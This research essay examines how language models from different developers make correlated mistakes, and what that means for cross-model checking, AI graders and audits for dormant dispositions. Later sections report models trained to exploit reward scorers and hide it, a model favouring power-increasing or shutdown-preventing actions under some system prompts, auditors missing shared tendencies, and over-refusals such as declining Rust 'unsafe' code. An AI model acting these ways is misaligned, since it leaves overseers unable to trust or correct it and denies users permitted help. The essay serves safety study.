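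Liu summarises this as a floor near zero on maths and higher on science, but OlympiadBench doesn't fit, because its floor is higher than GPQA's. The two zeros are also weak evidence, since a true rate of up to about 5 per cent could still produce no shared errors in 60 questions.

Liu inspected the six agreed errors on GPQA and found that in two of them the models were right and the grading program had failed to recognise the format of their answers. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Liu counts this as a real shared mistake, though it is close to a formatting difference. The other three, including the 2500 revolutions, are clearer mistakes. In one, all four models matched an absorption line to the hydrogen line that astronomers most often associate with it, while the key's answer was cold gas between the stars. This puts the floor on GPQA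 between 1.5 and 3 per cent.

The figure for MMLU-Pro needs even more caution. The number of options explains very little of the agreement, although Liu argues that having ten options forces wrong models to give the same wrong answer. If four wrong models each picked one of the nine wrong options at random, all four would agree only once in 729 times. Either the models are strongly drawn to the same wrong option, or some answers marked wrong are right. The majority answer was correct on only 46 per cent of these questions, which is low for models of this strength and makes a grading problem more plausible.

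The formula does badly on this test, predicting a floor of 41 per cent, because it assumes that only one wrong answer is common among the models. When Liu allowed for several common wrong answers, the prediction fell to 15.5 per cent. Across all seven tests, the revised formula's average error was 0.9 percentage points.

A low floor can also make agreement between models look more trustworthy than it is. On GPQA, all four models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and Liu's grader marked six of those shared answers wrong. Those six are 3 per cent of all the questions, but 23 per cent of the ones on which the models agreed. On MATH-500, by contrast, the models agreed on 85 per cent of the problems and were right on 99.5 per cent of those.

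Models from different companies still make correlated errors. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between three of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.47 between the models from four developers. Calculating the floor for a new field also requires a few hundred questions with known answers, because accuracy, ρ and s all depend on knowing which answers are wrong, and the models' agreement alone doesn't show that.

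### When sharing slows detection

The previous section's formula for the wait until the first report included only reports from users. Adding comparisons between models shows when a shared failure takes longer to find than one that only a single model has.

Suppose that each developer cross-checks a fraction c of its model's uses against another developer's model. Let d be the chance that such a check catches a failure which only the first model has. As before, people use each developer's models n times a day, p is the chance that a use triggers the failure, and r is the chance that whoever sees the result reports it. For a failure in one developer's model, the expected number of detections a day is about

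n p (r + c d).

If all N developers' models have the failure and give the same wrong output, cross-checks catch none of it and users make about N n p r reports a day. Sharing therefore speeds up detection only if N r is greater than r + c d, which means

r > c d/(N − 1).

With four developers, c = 1 per cent and d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.3 per cent. Sharing speeds detection if users recognise and report more than three instances in a thousand, and delays it otherwise. The expected waits below use n = 10 million and p = one in a million, as in the earlier example.

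| r | Failure in one developer's model | Same failure in all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 days | 2.5 days |
| 3 in 1,000 | 8 days | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days | 25 days |
| 1 in a million | 11 days | 68 years |

This is an illustration, and nobody has measured these values together. It assumes that the developers have the same number of users, that they choose at random which uses to cross-check, and that p and r are the same whether or not a failure is shared. It also leaves out cross-checks that other developers run on their own models. Those could expose an idiosyncratic failure too, so including them would raise the threshold.

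The most doubtful assumption is the value of d. At 10 million uses a day, checking 1 per cent means 100,000 comparisons for each developer. If the answers differ in one case out of five, people have to look into 20,000 differences a day, most of which will be harmless. If they look into only one in a hundred, d falls from 0.9 to 0.009 and the threshold falls to 0.003 per cent. Sharing would then speed up detection even in the third row of the table. A developer that rarely follows up its comparisons gets little benefit from them, so it loses little when a failure is shared.

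The calculation also depends on every developer's model having the failure. Suppose instead that there are five developers, and that each cross-check uses one of the other four developers' models at random. If two or three developers' models share a failure, comparisons find it 1.5 times as fast as an idiosyncratic one, because having more models with the failure outweighs the checks that miss it when both models share it. If four have it, comparisons find it as fast as an idiosyncratic one. Comparisons find nothing only when all five have it. One model without the failure is therefore enough to remove the delay, provided that people investigate the differences and don't just accept the majority's answer. This is a good reason to include one model built by a different method, even if it is less accurate than the rest, as Littlewood and Miller's result also suggests.

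### The faults that comparison leaves behind

Comparison also makes shared faults a larger proportion of those that remain. Suppose four developers' models have 100 distinct faults between them, of which 80 each occur in only one model and 20 occur in all four with identical wrong outputs. If comparison leads the developers to remove 90 per cent of the first group and none of the second, 8 single-model faults and 20 shared faults remain. The shared faults then make up 71 per cent of the total, up from 20 per cent.

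The effect is stronger for someone who uses only one of the models. If the idiosyncratic faults are spread evenly, each model starts with 20 of them and the 20 shared ones. Afterwards it has two idiosyncratic faults and all 20 shared ones, so 91 per cent of its remaining faults are shared. The number of distinct faults across all the models has fallen by 72 per cent, but the number in any one model has fallen by only 45 per cent.

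Popov and Littlewood consider it intuitively obvious that back-to-back testing makes programs more reliable but less diverse. The models in the example have improved, but a second round of comparison will find far fewer faults than the first. If a developer sees its model disagree with others less and less often, it should take this as a sign that comparison can find few further faults, even though many may remain. Filtering training examples by whether several judge models agree probably changes the mix of errors in training data in the same way.

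Other kinds of testing do not necessarily have this effect. The NASA experimenters compared each program with the reference program, which removed many of the similar faults along with the others. The most widespread problem affected 15 programs before that testing, and no similar fault that remained afterwards affected more than five.

### Where disagreement finds errors

Despite these limits, disagreement can be a useful sign of error when models fail differently. Liu also tried a method close to the original back-to-back testing, running programs written by different models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. When all the programs behaved alike, 95.2 per cent passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9 per cent when they didn't.

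Comparing full answers can take a lot of computation, since every model has to write one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a method that takes less, in which the second model only reads the first model's answer. It assigns a probability to each piece of text in turn. If the answer wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, the second model may assign that year a low probability. Gorbett and Jana average the logarithms of these probabilities to calculate a score called cross-model perplexity, which is higher when the probabilities are lower.

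The score was judged by how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, which a useless score would do half the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cross-model perplexity did this 73 per cent of the time on average, against 59 per cent for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. The gap was largest for confident mistakes. For answers from OLMo-7B, the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance, but the score from Qwen-7B, a model of the same size, ranked the wrong answer higher 90 per cent of the time.

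The second model did not always do better. On the TriviaQA test, Llama-3-8B's own perplexity predicted its mistakes better than Qwen-7B's did. All the models in this study were also small by current standards. The study of over 350 models in the first section found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong, so the same method may work less well on the strongest ones. Even in this study, the second model could help only where it did not share the misconception, since otherwise it would also have given the wrong answer a high probability.

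Comparison is more reliable when someone checks a new version of a program against the old one. Vouk and McAllister point out that mistakes introduced by a change are unlikely to be in both versions, and that the tester only wants to know what the change has broken. Comparing GPT-4o's answers before and after the April 2025 update would have been a test of this kind. Testers can do a related check when a program moves to a new system. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe language models that translated database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They checked 216 pieces of code against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. This kind of check treats the old system as the standard, so it won't find faults that the old system already had.

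Disagreement between models can also be informative on questions about values, which often have no single right answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two good principles. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. They sent the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each principle, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

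Some of these differences directly revealed failures in particular models. One user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust. Some larger models refused, apparently because of the word, while smaller ones provided the code. Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a plan for studying synthetic biology because of a filter for biological weapons. This refusal was found because Claude 4 Sonnet responded differently.

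Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification for how its models should behave. On the requests where the models disagreed most, all five broke the specification or came close to breaking it 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. The researchers trace many of these cases to contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. Ambiguous instructions cause disagreement when builders interpret them differently. Ambiguity also caused shared faults in the NASA experiment, but there the programmers had often misread the unclear passage in the same way, so their programs contained the same errors.

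The percentages depend heavily on who judges the responses. Three language models decided whether each response complied, and any two agreed only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. The 9.7 per cent comes from their majority verdict, and it rises to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough. If requests with little disagreement between the tested models were more than 14 times as numerous as those with more, most shared violations would be among them, despite their lower rate.

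Comparing the models with one another would have missed one of those violations, because all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification, which tells models to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The specification also asks for factual accuracy, so OpenAI might reasonably defend the refusals. But the question of whether they were a breach only came up because the researchers had a written standard to compare the models with.

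## Measuring how often different models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared mistakes in programs written by students and by AI agents, and in answers to test questions. The results depend a good deal on which measure they use.

### Choosing a measure

Plain agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree mostly on correct answers. The table compares two invented pairs of models, each answering 3,000 four-option questions. In the first pair, both models are 90 per cent accurate and their errors are unrelated. In the second, both are 60 per cent accurate, tend to fail on the same questions and usually pick the same wrong option.

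| | Accurate pair, unrelated errors | Weaker pair, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,430 | 1,440 |
| Only one right | 540 | 720 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 84 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 756 |
| **Plain agreement** | 81% | 73% |
| **Agreement when both are wrong** | 33% | 90% |
| **Correlation of failures** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Chance-adjusted agreement** | 0 | 0.54 |

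Plain agreement makes the first pair look more alike, although its models share only 10 errors, compared with 756 in the second pair. The other measures rank the pairs correctly but measure different things. Agreement when both are wrong is the chance that two wrong answers match. The correlation of failures shows whether the models fail on the same questions, whatever they answer. Calculating how many errors a comparison would miss requires both how often the two models are wrong together and how often their answers then match. In the second pair, both models are wrong on 28 per cent of questions and give the same answer on 90 per cent of those, so comparing their answers would miss the errors on 25 per cent of all questions.

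Chance-adjusted agreement starts from the agreement that two models of known accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. For the second pair this is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41 per cent. The adjusted score is then

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a more refined score in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. According to Kim and colleagues, it adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options. Two models that lean towards the same wrong option can therefore count as similar even if one chooses a different option.

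*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) objects that this score counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Its own measure takes the cases in which at least one model is wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. In the table, that is 2 per cent for the first pair and 48 per cent for the second. The study then adjusts for how often other models give matching wrong answers to the same questions. This makes comparisons between pairs fairer, since some questions have a very tempting wrong option. But it also partly hides failures common to the whole industry, because an error that every model tends to make raises the baseline too.

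### Twenty-seven programs and their critics

By the 1980s engineers were relying on separately written programs to fail independently. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the Swedish state railways used the same approach for signals near Gothenburg. The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

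Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and to report 241 yes-or-no results along the way. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program, counting a failure if any of the 241 results was wrong.

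Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made the shared mistakes. One of these was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot 180 degrees. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought that people might make many similar mistakes, or that similar mistakes might survive because compilers and tests catch the more random ones.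 If the latter is true, ordinary testing would leave a growing share of shared faults behind, as comparison does.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the experiment a small classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

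Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Unrelated faults can still make programs fail together, so a low count of identical faults does not show independence. They added that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Their strongest point is that a NASA experiment got the same result. Its 20 navigation programs, which teams wrote with methods closer to UCLA's, also failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote the paper on that experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

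Another critic, Mark Joseph, raised a point that matters more for finding errors. Knight and Leveson had counted programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed, but a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. They replied that a voting system without a majority has also failed, because its purpose is to keep working. That is a good answer for an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction holds for someone who compares outputs to find faults, because two different wrong outputs still show that something is wrong.

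In this experiment the distinction may not have mattered much. Knight and Leveson got the same figures when they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results. Each result is a yes or a no, so programs that failed together had probably made the same error in the same result, though Knight and Leveson don't say so directly in their reply.

Voting also helped, despite the shared failures. According to the reply, groups of three programs failed on about 40 of every million inputs on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one in a million.

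### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of a coding tool, a model and a programming language, using five tools and 23 models. The tools included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and they ran those 48 programs on the million inputs.

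| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python, Rust |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The ratio of 429 to 115 understates the overlap, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The paper's other counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those programs failed on no others. The 16 included programs in all three languages and from more than one tool. By contrast, most of the 115 expected coincidences are chance overlaps with the worst program.

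The main cause is a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the triangle is nearly flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

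Programs with this mistake get the same yes-or-no result wrong, so many of their outputs probably match. The paper's figures don't establish this because they record only whether each program failed on an input.

Comparing a faulty program with any of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test would have revealed the circle mistake. None of those 11 failed on any input, so each would have given a different output from the faulty program on all 419 inputs.

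Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority result from each. Failures fell from an average of 387 per million for one program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. Much of this gain comes from outvoting the worst program. Without that program, the published counts give averages of about 173 for one program and 123 for a group. Voting can't help on the 419 inputs if two of the three programs have the circle mistake.

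The experiment covers one problem, with one program from each combination. The specification has been public for decades, so models may have seen solutions to it, including faulty ones. That exposure would be a real cause of shared failure, but it may make the overlap larger here than on a new problem.

### Wrong answers from 350 language models

Kim and colleagues made the largest of these measurements for language models. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions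 have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picking. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

More accurate models can be much more likely to make the same mistakes. According to the regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, this rises to about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In the Hugging Face data, the same change in accuracy adds about 5 points, and coming from the same company adds about 7.

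Some of that increase may come from mistakes in the answer keys. Suppose that 2 per cent of the keys are wrong and the models' real errors are unrelated. Two models with a true accuracy of 70 per cent will appear to agree on 38 per cent of their joint errors, not far above chance. For two models with a true accuracy of 97 per cent, the figure is 93 per cent, because nearly all their apparent joint errors are questions on which both are right and the key is wrong. Wrong keys can't easily explain why almost every pair, including pairs of weak models, agrees more often than chance. But they are a good reason to inspect the questions before concluding that the best models share misconceptions.

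Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and compared a quarter of the ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated. In a simulation with 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the employers had picked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may well have been unsuitable, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate. But if all the models wrongly rated an applicant as unsuitable, every employer would reject that applicant and none would have a reason to look again.

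### Results from 2026

Newer models still show the pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87 per cent on average chose the same wrong option. This isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent on HELM, which is an average over pairs of models. The 87 per cent is also too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because those count as 100 per cent agreement.

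Even so, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and there were only five that all 15 got wrong, so comparing all the models' answers would have given a warning about nearly every error. The difficulty would have been deciding which model to believe. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for Gemini alone. But the majority was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average accuracy of about 75 per cent, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Voting helps someone who doesn't know which model is best in their field, and who could only find out by testing the models on questions whose answers they already know.

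The same study found that the strongest models cluster together regardless of who developed them. This finding is based on plain agreement, which has the problem described earlier. Two models that are each at least 85 per cent accurate must agree on the right answer to at least 70 per cent of the questions, even if they never share an error.

The study behind the objection to Goel and colleagues' score is better evidence on this point. It covers 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten groups of tests, with each question repeated five times per model. On average, pairs of models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, even after adjusting for tempting wrong options.

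The researchers also tried to use models' ordinary writing to predict which pairs would fail alike. They ran two models' answers to the same open-ended request through a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If the two answers compressed together take up little more space than one alone, the models probably write in similar ways. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the average overlap score was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation was only −0.22. A developer with no test for its own field could use this method to choose a second model, but that model would probably still share errors with the first.

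Neither of these 2026 studies shows whether overlap is growing, since neither follows successive generations of models on the same questions.

### When one model grades another

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of another because human grading is slow. Suppose that the grader answers each question itself and marks the other model right if the two answers match. The error in the resulting score is

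judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, grader wrong).

A model's score rises when it makes the same mistake as its grader, and falls when it answers correctly but the grader is wrong. In the example below, the grader is 80 per cent accurate, and when a model and the grader are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
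|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Same wrong answer as the grader | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Right where the grader is wrong | 3% | 12% |
| Judged accuracy | 67.2% | 82.8% |

On the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found that each grader scored models weaker than itself too high, especially those from its own company, and models stronger than itself too low. With this pattern, a real difference of 30 points shrinks to about 16. Kim and colleagues also report that Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them (affinity bias), and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

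A grader that shares a model's errors marks them right. This makes the total wrong and, worse for someone looking for failures, leaves those errors unexamined, because developers usually investigate the answers marked wrong. The grader also marks some correct answers wrong, and the developer may then train the model to give the grader's mistaken answer. Using several graders helps only if their errors differ.

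Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and model against known answers. Another remedy is to give the grader a correct answer so that it doesn't have to supply its own. In the Colombian study, legal experts wrote reference answers to 737 open questions, and two language models judged how well each response matched them. Human experts scored a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written each one, and they ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.88. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct scores, though, because a grader that scores every model too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

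### Overlap that isn't shared ignorance

Two models can choose the same wrong option without sharing a false belief. Suppose two models know nothing about a set of four-option questions and each guesses A 80 per cent of the time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the models will give the same wrong answer in about 74 per cent of the cases where both are wrong. If they guessed all four letters equally often, the figure would be 33 per cent.

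Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 fairly small models 500 questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions all depended on one piece of knowledge that some models lacked. Apart from some models being better than others, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the right answer. Much of it came from a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81 per cent of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose answer was A.

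Ali separated the two explanations by changing the order of the options. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge keeps failing the question wherever the right answer is placed, whereas the errors of a model that merely prefers a letter depend on the answer's position. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the right answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, whichever letter it prefers. Only a weak pattern remained after this check, and it depended largely on two pairs of nearly identical models and on Llama-3.2-1B. Ding also shuffled the options on GPQA and found that part of a model's apparent confidence came from their position.

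The way researchers run a test can have a similar effect. Language models choose their words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. When Ali used one seed for every question in a run, a draw that favoured B on one question favoured it on others, so the results on those questions rose and fell together. Putting the same worked examples before every question also linked the results. In one model, this happened because the model copied the answer letters from the examples. When each answer had its own seed and the examples did not vary, Ali found no such links within a model.

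These results don't refute the larger studies. Ali looked for links between different questions, while Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers to the same question. A preference for one letter also can't explain why some programs make the same mistake about circles. But anyone who measures overlap with multiple-choice questions should rotate the options and use separate seeds before treating the result as a measure of shared ignorance.

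The questions can also be at fault. Of the ten questions the models found hardest in the Colombian study, two relied on a document the models had not received, one concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In the coding experiment, the specification left open how to measure an angle. Two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding, and some Gemini programs counted as failing because they did not use the reference program's method.

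### Unknown answers and hidden dispositions

Measuring how often models make the same mistake requires knowing the right answers. Knight and Leveson mention two earlier experiments whose organisers assumed that programs were correct whenever their outputs agreed. Those experiments would have counted a shared error as a success, so they could not have found one.

An overlap figure measured in a well-checked field may not hold in one that nobody checks. Overlap might be higher there, because uncorrected mistakes can spread through the text that all the models train on. It might also be lower, because questions in such fields are often open-ended, and two wrong answers can differ in many more ways than on a four-option test. Measurement has a limit even with a perfect answer key. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*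 that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent where failures must be extraordinarily rare.

These results concern errors of knowledge, judgement and coding. None measures a misaligned disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users or sabotage work. But they weaken the assumption that models from separate companies will have different dispositions simply because the companies are separate. Common training text, similar training methods and training on other models' outputs could pass on a disposition as well as a factual error, so shared dispositions are plausible, though these results don't show that any exist.

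The size of the overlap does not carry over to dormant dispositions either. The 60 per cent on HELM is a share of the questions on which both models failed. If two models have a dormant disposition and the test never includes its trigger, the disposition causes no failures to count. The circle mistake is a partial analogy. A program with that mistake alone failed on 419 inputs in a million and had a 92 per cent chance of passing the 200 entry tests. Random testing found the mistake because it used a million inputs and a reference program. Some of those inputs were bound to set the mistake off, whereas a trigger such as a particular name or date may never come up in a random test.

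The findings on grading apply more directly to dispositions, because an AI system that checks another model's behaviour can miss a bad tendency they share. How often this happens is unknown, because these studies tested graders only on answers that were right or wrong.

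## Searching for behaviour that appears only under rare conditions

As explained in the first section, comparing models' answers reveals a dormant disposition only if the input contains its trigger and at least one of the models lacks the disposition. Researchers who compare the internals of two models also need one of them to lack it, because they are looking for differences.

Comparison with a second model matters more for some dispositions than for others. Anyone reading the code can recognise an obvious security hole without it, but a reader may need a neutral answer for comparison to notice that a model slants its advice on certain policy questions towards one government's interests.

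The methods for finding such behaviour need different amounts of access, and sharing hinders some much more than others.

| Method | What it needs | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from test samples | Answers to many queries, or their probabilities | None |
| Automated search by an AI auditor | Permission to send messages | Little, unless the auditor has the disposition too |
| Audit of weights and training data | The model's internals and training data | Helps if several developers audit their own models |
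| Model diffing | The internals of two models | Hinders it if both models have the disposition |

### Forecasting from test samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict from a small test whether a behaviour will appear in much heavier use. A model that answers a query harmlessly once may answer it harmfully on another try, so the method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test may include none of them.

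To estimate them, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

Q(n) = c + k log n,

where c and k are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

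For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Asking 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly produce no bad answers, but the line through these two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
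| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

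Another experiment by Jones and colleagues tests something closer to a dormant disposition, with the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) as the trigger. They wrote 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, increase the model's power or prevent a shutdown. They then forecast how often a prompt would make the model favour the bad action, using tests in which none had. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The questions were multiple choice, so the model might behave differently in a real task.

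The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that nobody adapts their requests to the model's weaknesses. It also works best when the behaviour becomes gradually more likely as queries get closer to the trigger. If a model misbehaves only when a request names one particular company, the probability of misbehaviour may be almost zero for all 1,000 test queries that omit the name, and a line fitted to their scores won't predict how the model behaves when the name appears.

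Measuring very small probabilities also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the original model gives an answer with probability p and the altered one gives it with probability q, each harmful answer from the altered model counts as p/q of an answer. Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 tries. There is only a 5 per cent chance that 500 ordinary samples will include a harmful answer. If the altered model answers harmfully half the time, 500 samples contain about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/5,000, which gives the right estimate of 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples. But someone still has to supply the query, so the method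 does not find what triggers the behaviour.

Both methods examine one model at a time, so they work equally well whether or not other models share the disposition. But they need a description of the behaviour in advance and a way to recognise it in an answer.

### Automated searches

Another approach is to have an AI system look for queries that trigger bad behaviour. Anthropic's tool Petri gives an AI auditor an instruction about what to explore, and the auditor holds a long conversation with the target model in a simulated environment. A judge model then scores the transcript.

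*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows that audit results can depend on conversation length. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on differently filtered chat data and ran 1,500 Petri audits of each version. With up to 30 turns per conversation, one filtered version scored slightly better on average than the unfiltered version (2.91 compared with 2.95 on a ten-point scale of how concerning the behaviour was). With up to 10 turns, the unfiltered version did better. Differences this small may be noise, but a disposition that takes 20 turns to emerge would not appear in a 10-turn audit.

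GPT-5.5 was both auditor and judge in that experiment, which leaves no second opinion if it shares a disposition with the target.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes SURF, a program that starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting users without good reason. SURF builds prompts from many attributes, tests them, and concentrates on the combinations of attributes that most often produce the failure. The researchers found that such unintended behaviour was widespread in frontier models.

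A search like this depends on partly correct inputs making the failure more likely. Suppose that a failure requires a particular topic, tone and format, with 50 options for each. If each correct choice makes the failure a little more likely, the search can find them one at a time by trying about 150 options. If the failure appears only when all three are right, there are 125,000 combinations to try. A disposition that requires such an exact combination is hard to find whether or not other models share it.

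Auditors also report problems that are not there. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests an AI auditor on models with 14 planted quirks and on student models distilled from them. The auditor reads a model's answers and either describes its hidden quirk or concludes that it has none. When the auditor read three answers to a direct question, its description was at least partly right 78 per cent of the time for students and 38 per cent for the original models. But the researchers used their knowledge of the quirk to select the version of each student that disclosed it most often, which nobody could do in a real audit.

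The same auditor rarely cleared a quirk-free model when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal. It usually reported something vague and harmless that could apply to most models. A quirk-free model is therefore useful even when an auditor examines only one suspect model, because it shows what the auditor reports when there is nothing to find. Nobody can make this check properly if every available model has the disposition.

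### Audits with access to weights and data

Marks and colleagues reported the best-known audit experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the program that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues note in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that the auditing techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into patterns, called features, that often correspond to a recognisable idea.

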